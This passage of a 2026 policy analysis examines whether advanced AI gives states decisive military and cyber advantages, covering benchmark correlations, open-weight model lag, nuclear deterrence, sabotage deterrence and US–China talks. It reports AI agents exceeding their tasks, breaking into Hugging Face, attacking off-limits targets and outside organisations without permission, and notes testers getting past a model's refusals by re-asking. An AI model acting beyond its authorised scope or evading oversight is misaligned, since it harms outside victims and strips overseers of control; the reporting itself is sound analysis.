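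Companies outside the programme also benefited. Independent researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards reported about half as many in the software of companies with Mythos Preview, and more in the software of other companies.

We can learn more from Mosk's data about criminals than about intelligence services. A criminal who learns of a flaw has a reason to use it before people install the patch. An intelligence service may save an unknown flaw for years and use it against one carefully chosen target, so its use would not appear in the public record within a month, if ever.

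Other tests give defenders less reason for confidence. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models attacked and repaired software in five private environments, which the models could not have seen in training. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. Some repairs were incomplete. In 92 of 524 follow-up tests (about 18 per cent), a different attack succeeded after the defender had stopped the first one. The tests were not independent of one another, so that percentage is only a rough guide.

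These results are compatible with Mosk's. The companies in Project Glasswing have large security teams that can check a fix and send it to customers. A hospital with machines that nobody has updated for ten years has neither advantage, and publishing a flaw in its software may even help an attacker who had not known about it. Advanced models probably favour defenders at rich, well-organised companies and attackers almost everywhere else, at least until other organisations can update their systems.

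Whose software gets repaired also affects the balance of power. American programs run all over the world, so repairing one protects both Chinese and American users who install the repair. Mythos Preview was not used to repair programs written by Chinese and Russian companies, and Mosk warns that restricted release makes security unequal between companies in different countries.

### Does a lead in one field mean a lead in many?

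A state that leads in fighter aircraft may be behind in submarines, because different engineers and factories produce them. General-purpose models, however, tend to make marked gains in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time, according to Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in February 2026. If this continues, they argue, the group that first reaches one threshold "will be the first to achieve many". The developer with the best model for cyber attacks might then also have the best one for designing materials and planning military supplies.

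Researchers can check part of this claim with benchmarks, which are standard tests of particular skills. Epoch AI ranked models on a set of benchmarks and measured the rank correlation between each pair, where 1 means the models are in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

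These correlations are high, but they leave room for different leaders. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in mathematics, and the same models rank 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5 in coding. The formula for rank correlation is

1 − 6D / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. That is about what Epoch AI found, yet the best model at mathematics is only second at coding, and the best at coding is third at mathematics.

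Other researchers have asked how much of the variation in scores a single factor could explain. The factor would explain 100 per cent if one number for each model could predict all its results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows the factor over time.

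| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 models, 4 benchmarks | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 models, 4 benchmarks | 64% |

All three analyses found a strong common factor, which supports Pruet and colleagues, but part of that factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so including both produces high correlations even if the best models of 2025 have quite different strengths. Epoch AI warns of this in its own figures. A state wants to know how it compares with today's rivals, and models from 2019 are of very little use for that.

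Krakauer's results suggest that the best models are becoming less alike. The common factor weakened when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. These models did especially well on problems that need long chains of reasoning, such as hard mathematics, while other models did better on tests of broad knowledge. But his last period includes only four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so one factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

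After removing the common factor, Epoch AI also found a weaker pattern in which some models were good at tasks that require many actions on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and its models did not become equally good at everything else.

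Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds, though Epoch AI considers its finding slight evidence for the contingent one.

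In a deep world, a state that fell behind would be behind in every field and could catch up only by building a better general model. In a contingent world, it could put its money and data into cyber attacks and match the leader there while remaining behind in biology. Pruet and colleagues also allow for this possibility when they describe "spiky AI", which has extraordinary ability in a few areas, such as cyber security.

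For now, the leading developers have the money to improve many skills at once, so they may have broad leads even if each skill has to be improved separately. Benchmarks can't show whether those leads extend to military planning or negotiation, because most of them test skills where answers are easy to check.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models, which a foreign army could run for itself, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was eight points, which Epoch AI says is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart.

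AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older American ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
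| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It adds that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced the first model to finish the 32-step attack. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. But it completed an average of only 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

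The gap was wider on ExploitBench. The best American models took complete control of the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A rival can nearly match the best models on general benchmarks and still be far behind in a skill of military value. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. If the original model refuses to help with cyber attacks, its answers will contain little for the new model to learn from.

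AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even at $85 each, thousands of attempts would cost a state less than one missile. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

### What a lead of a few months is good for

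These comparisons measure the delay between public releases, so the developer's real lead is longer. OpenAI knew at least four weeks before releasing Astra that the model might be at the Critical level.

A defender can use the time to repair software before attackers have an equally good model. AISI calls this a window for preparation. Four months may be enough for a browser, which updates itself on most computers within days, but it is far too short for a power station that can replace its control systems only during planned shutdowns.

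An attacker can use a short lead in cyber operations to gain advantages that last much longer. A rival that catches up in September can't undo the theft of its weapon designs in May. An intruder may also leave hidden ways back into a network that keep working until someone finds them. An air force's lead in dogfighting software, by contrast, is worth nothing until there is a fight, and may be gone by then.

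A stock of secret software flaws loses value faster once other models can find the same flaws, because somebody will report and repair them. A state that has collected such flaws for a possible war may therefore feel pressure to use them early. It also has to choose between keeping a flaw secret, which leaves its own companies exposed if they use the same software, and having it repaired, which also protects its enemies.

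The owner can also use the lead to improve its next model, since a model that is good at finding flaws is usually good at writing code.

### Agents that went beyond their task

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which had no way to harm anyone outside its game, an agent with general skills and an internet connection can act almost anywhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a cyber test called ExploitGym. Hugging Face fended them off with the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder.

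Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack the company, but they had a goal, the skill to pursue it in an unexpected way and a route out of the test. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved its security. That delay is a little over a tenth of a four-month lead.

OpenAI then built a simulated version of the test, with tempting targets that were off-limits to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

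On 28 September, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that the target relies on. Both results can be correct, because Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of cheating OpenAI tested for without learning to stay within its task in general. AISI's result is more worrying because a state can't test an agent in every situation it will meet.

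AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The agents had access to the open internet and worked with some safety filters turned off. In October AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack.

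AISI is part of the British government, so a state's own agents had acted against outsiders without anyone in the government deciding that they should. A foreign country that traced such an attack back to London might reasonably take it for a deliberate operation. If the same thing happened to a military network during a crisis, the British government would have to persuade its opponent that the attack was an accident, perhaps within hours and without revealing much about the system responsible.

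## Would the first general AI give one state a decisive advantage?

A lead of a few months in cyber operations can help a state steal secrets or repair its own software, but it won't let the state impose its will on every rival. Some writers think the first general AI would give a state that power, especially if it soon led to a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied it to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also accepts that such an advantage is possible, but warns that a state that tried to gain it would probably provoke an attack or lose control of its own AI.

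The argument has four premises:

1. General AI speeds up research in every military field at once. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers who fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. A small lead grows. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and has 10,000 copies. Even if all of them together made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.
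3. The leader turns its inventions into usable power before rivals can catch up or attack. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be enough, and possibly a lead of a few months.
4. The leader can keep its position. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can stop any threat to its rule.

If any of these premises is false, the first state to build general AI might still gain a great deal, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first state would gain such an advantage, and point out that this view also assumes the state can control its AI. Other experts accept most of the premises but expect the AI itself to end up in charge.

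### A lead in one weapon and a lead in research

A state that falls behind in one weapon can usually compensate with another. Most countries responded to the aircraft carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles, and a country with worse fighter pilots, human or artificial, can buy more air defences. Aschenbrenner accepts this for technologies such as stealth and hypersonic missiles. He thinks superintelligence is different because the leader could apply it to submarines, missiles and air defences at once, so a rival would be behind in whatever it used to compensate.

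Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

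The 1991 Gulf War is good evidence that a broad technological lead can decide battles, but much weaker evidence that such a lead lets a state impose its will on all its rivals. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the coalition had spent decades building its equipment and training people to use it, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### Would research speed up everywhere?

Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, illustrate how badly faster research could upset military planning. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would advance by a century's worth of research by 2040. The last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science of finding it would already be 50 years ahead of what planners expected at the end of its service.

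However, weapons research takes more than thinking. Engineers also have to make new materials, fire missiles and find out what breaks. Even if an AI generates 1,000 ideas for a better engine in one morning, they need somewhere to test them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists quoted by Pruet and colleagues, describe another problem: if AI makes good predictions from a wrong theory, scientists may keep the theory for longer, which could slow progress in their field.

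Supporters of the argument can reply that automated laboratories would run many experiments at once and that better simulations would make some experiments unnecessary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that gives them some support. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But AI experts don't necessarily know how long it takes to test weapons such as torpedoes.

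General AI will probably speed up software, mathematics and cyber operations before it speeds up fields that depend on slow experiments. A rival would then have some time to offset the leader's advantage with missiles, submarines or other equipment that already works.

### Would a small lead grow or disappear?

Bostrom thought the answer depended on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had started. If it took many years, several projects would be under way at once and none would be likely to get far ahead.

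Even in a fast transition, a rival could shorten the leader's advantage by copying its work. Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to steal the most important algorithms, and even the trained models, unless American companies greatly improved their security. A stolen model that could do AI research would be especially valuable, because the thief could use it to automate its own research. If the thief also took fewer precautions, it might overtake the developer. Aschenbrenner uses this risk to argue for better security, but it also weakens his claim that whoever gets there first will dominate.

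A rival may also be able to learn secrets without spies. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it hidden for years until researchers elsewhere published the same idea. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a capable AI could independently rediscover many secrets about the physical world. A rival's AI could work out the design of a new weapon even if the leading state kept the blueprints safe.

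However, a thief with few chips can do less research with a stolen model, and a six-month delay in copying matters more if progress accelerates.

In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In 2026 several companies had models of similar quality, and open-weight models were only months behind. Anthropic was talking about later generations, so it could still turn out to be right. The public models give little sign of such a lead, but a company could have a much larger one with unreleased models.

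### From inventions to armed forces

An invention makes a state more powerful only after people have built it and learned to use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology most helps the state that spreads it furthest through its economy, which may not be the state that invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead as an industrial power, partly because it trained many mechanical engineers, who put machine tools to use across industries.

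Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing useful products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories were slow to adopt electricity because owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. To gain more, they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around many small motors.

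CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or soon will, but concludes that a state that owned it would not automatically dominate. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. CNAS lists five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: economic growth, influence over global information, new military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and political effects. Loss of control would leave the state worse off, and the political effects might too if automation turned its citizens against each other.

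Even extraordinary growth would take time to produce a decisive economic lead. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could bring growth of tens of per cent a year. Suppose two states start with equal economies, and one grows by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent. The leader's economy would be only 1.27 times the size of its rival's after one year, and about 11 times after ten. The rival would be badly outmatched by then, but it would have had years to copy the technology, find allies or attack.

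The best reply to the argument that adoption would be slow is that some kinds of power need very little adoption. A state could run an AI with superhuman hacking ability from a single data centre, without building new factories or retraining its army. Unlike electricity, general AI might also do much of the work of its own adoption, for instance by designing the production line and teaching people to run it.

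But people would still have to agree to the changes, as James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI might have a brilliant idea for using swarms of drones, but officers, companies and politicians would have conflicting interests in how to build and use them. Adoption capacity theory raises the same doubt, because an AI's far greater intelligence would not by itself persuade an admiral to scrap the fleet.

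### Nuclear forces that survive a first strike

Fearon's main argument concerns nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, a determined great power could have conquered a country like that without a strong ally. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous, even for a country with far better weapons and thousands more warheads.

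Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a government usually cares more about its own survival than a foreign power cares about removing it.

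To escape retaliation, the leader in AI would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of those launched. Finding every missile submarine would be hard, and the rival might also have mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons. Fearon points out that such an attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could test it under real conditions. If an attack had 1,000 steps that all had to work, and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of success would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Planners could provide backups for many of the steps, but without a realistic test they might not discover which ones needed them.

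A perfect defence looks even harder. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. That was a great success against conventional warheads, but if every drone and missile had carried a nuclear warhead, the three or so that got through could have destroyed three cities.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do much better against a rival's nuclear forces. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and drones the size of mice might secretly find and sabotage the rival's weapons. Fearon replies that a state whose missiles no longer worked could hide small nuclear devices in the enemy's country or send them underwater into its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American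 missile defences. A state can also disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, which would make them much harder to hack.

Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. Fearon accepts that an AI that could control the minds of enemy commanders would defeat deterrence, but he objects that if people can credit AI with any power they imagine, no defence will ever look good enough. His countermeasures are more convincing because most of them use technology that states already have. They are less reassuring for a state with a small arsenal, which might not be able to build new defences as fast as the leader found ways around them.

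The balance of power could still change a great deal despite nuclear deterrence. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the first state to build general AI might be able to coerce many states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. It might also win disputes that a nuclear rival did not consider worth the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of lead "subnuclear dominance". It is considerably more plausible than what they call a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome nuclear weapons as well.

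Nuclear weapons also do not protect a state from economic decline. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. A state that used general AI to outgrow its rivals for decades might not need to attack them.

The only nuclear monopoly in history is a further reason to doubt that the leader could keep its position. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The American arsenal was small, and the country's leaders did not want another world war. Bostrom argues that an AI might not have the doubts and disagreements that hold human governments back. That may be so, but a state that let an AI make such decisions would no longer be imposing its own will.

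### How the expectation of a lead could start a war

Governments act on what they believe, and many powerful people already believe that AI will decide which country dominates. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Chinese leaders took that literally, they might see an American breakthrough as a threat to their country's survival, even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. Private ownership of the AI might not reassure them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's work on AlphaGo as part of American state power.

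A state that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both are evidence that fear of a rival's breakthrough can make an attack seem reasonable, though neither attack took place.

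Pruet and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how AI improves. They describe a country that will always be behind another in AI and has to decide whether to wait or sabotage the leader's project. Waiting is bearable if AI improves gradually, but sabotage looks more attractive if a small improvement suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage. AI may also improve unevenly, a pattern they call "spiky AI".

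As an example with invented numbers, suppose sabotage would certainly stop the leader's project but would do 30 units of harm to the lagging state, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.

| How the leader's AI improves | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of sabotage | Lagging state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 10 | 30 | Wait |
| Abruptly, with a 50% chance of costing the rival 100 | 50 | 30 | Strike |
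| Unevenly, with a lead in ordinary cyber attacks | 20 | 30 | Wait |
| Unevenly, with a 40% chance that it can find all missile submarines, costing the rival 100 | 40 | 30 | Strike |

A narrow system could therefore provoke an attack too, if it threatened something vital. General AI makes it harder for the lagging state to decide whether to attack, because it cannot easily tell which abilities the leader has or will have next.

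The lagging state may attack even if it thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely. If it stands to lose 100, it strikes when the probability of that advantage is above 30 per cent. Suppose its leaders give the first of the four premises a 75 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others a 75 per cent chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, which is high enough for them to attack.

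Pruet and colleagues also explain how a modest improvement in a planning system could have an abrupt effect. In war, a move that looks good may lead to disaster several decisions later, for instance when an army shifts its supplies to a place where the enemy can cut them off. A system that looks seven decisions ahead will miss a disaster that comes at the eighth, while one that looks eight ahead will avoid it and can set such traps for an opponent with the weaker system.

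The leader could try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its advantage. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a rival might not believe it. Breaking the promise may have almost no consequences for the leader once it is overwhelmingly powerful, even if it would have serious ones today, and a later government may be the one that has to keep it. A partly credible promise could still be enough. In the example, the leader only needs to bring the perceived risk down from 50 per cent to below 30.

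The example also leaves out some choices. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI, then copy it and use it better. An attack on American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to steal. Sabotage is also less attractive because it might only delay a project. These are good reasons to think a planned attack is unlikely, but they would matter less in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

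The contributors to the collection disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because nobody knows how close a rival is, so getting through it quickly might help. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous because companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on rivals being open about their progress, which seems least likely when each thinks the other is about to win.

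### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to build a superintelligence to dominate the others would expect its rivals to disable the project, so it would not try.

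Rivals could begin by spying on the leading state's project, then get insiders to tamper with its training data, by extortion if necessary. If that failed, they could launch open cyber attacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could do little to prevent this. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still hack it or recruit people inside it.

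Deterrence works only if the leader believes that the sabotage will succeed. Suppose the leader would gain 100 from a completed project and lose 40 from a disabled one. If it expects rivals to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its average result is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40, or −12, so it does not start. If it expects them to succeed only 60 per cent of the time, the average is +16, and it goes ahead.

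The main objection is that rivals may not know when to act. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but there is no equally clear sign that a company's ordinary AI research has become an attempt to dominate the world. Pruet and colleagues note that important advances might happen inside one data centre, almost invisible from outside. A rival could wait too long for proof, or act early and start a war over a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about which actions would lead to which responses, and more openness about data centres, though this openness would not reveal what the AI inside them had discovered.

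Threats of sabotage could also lead to actual sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gains 10 if neither sabotages the other and 4 if both do. If only one does, it gains 12 and its victim gains 1. Each country gains more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both do it and get 4 instead of 10. In Root's models, the possibility of AI-enabled "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when both countries take account of shared dangers, such as an AI that neither can control.

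### The Rideout strategy

RAND's alternative is to make the race less dangerous whoever is ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop defences against its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller do not want the country to slow down, nor do they assume that it has to win. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders with as many choices as possible.

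Resilience could change the lagging state's decision in the earlier example. If sabotage was certain to work, it would spare that state an expected loss of 50 but cause it a loss of 30. If backup data centres and better security cut the chance of success to 50 per cent, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of only 25, and waiting would become the better choice.

This is almost the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that nobody dares to try for a monopoly. They compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972 for fear of upsetting deterrence. A rival might see American resilience as preparation for a race that it could no longer stop, and attack before the work was finished.

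Cost is another difficulty. Mueller explained in 2025 that a state has to pay for most defences in advance and that an AI industry has many weak points, including chip factories, power stations, software and staff. An attacker can choose whichever is still exposed. The money and time spent on protection might also slow the research.

The Rideout strategy would be useful under a wider range of assumptions than the alternatives. Backup power and secure software would help against criminals and accidents even if nobody built AGI. The strategy would fail if superintelligence overwhelmed every defence within months, although threats of sabotage might well have failed by then too. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the United States and China, which might make each side's defences look less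 threatening to the other.

### Narrow tools without general AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argue that countries should build AI tools for particular purposes, such as medical research, and hold back general AI until people know how to control it. Both helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) focuses on systems that combine high intelligence, broad ability and autonomy, and proposes limits on the computing used to train and run AI. Tegmark argues that no country can win a race to build something it can't control, so each has a selfish reason to stop.

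Hendrycks and colleagues object that a voluntary halt would not last. Armed forces want some of the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking, and without a reliable way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Limits on computing would be easier to check than limits on ideas, because large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity. But these limits would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the computing required.

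Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, raised a more basic problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that general ability does not have to come from a single general system. A large collection of narrow services could do the same range of tasks, particularly if some of them developed new services. To design a missile, for example, engineers could use one service to find materials, another to simulate the airflow and a third to write the guidance software.

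Project Maven is partial evidence for Drexler's view, because its best-known saving in staff came before the system included a language model. People still had to choose the targets and decide how to use the results, so Maven fell far short of a general AI. But a state could gain a large advantage from narrow tools if it combined them well.

Tegmark and Aguirre could reply that a collection of tools is safer if people control each step. An engineer who has to approve the materials before the next service begins can notice a mistake or stop the work. That partly addresses the worry about loss of control, but does much less to preserve the balance of power, because the state can still build the missile. Approval also takes time, so a state in a hurry would want the services to pass work to each other automatically. Inspectors would then have to check how a state connected its tools as well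 as how capable each one was.

Drexler's view also weakens the case for a decisive advantage. If general ability comes from thousands of services that different companies and countries provide, there may be no moment when one state has it and the others don't.

### US–China talks on AI

Any agreement to hold back general AI would need at least the United States and China. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after another summit in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due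 by November.

The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal in AI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they recommend that the United States avoid provoking it into doing so. CNAS also wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AGI, but it wants Washington to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first, and to hold an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China. If Beijing learned of such plans, it would have more reason to make its own.

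Governments would find it difficult to negotiate limits on AI even if they trusted each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that military and civilian AI often look identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead form a "cartel" that requires military AI to have recognisable features, such as distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts, but an army that wanted to surprise an enemy would have a strong reason to cheat.

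An incident channel is a more modest step, but it could prevent a war if one country's AI agents attacked another country without permission, as agents attacked outside organisations in 2026. A quick explanation might stop the victim from retaliating. The channel would be less useful to a government that feared a secret breakthrough, because its rival could deny having made one.
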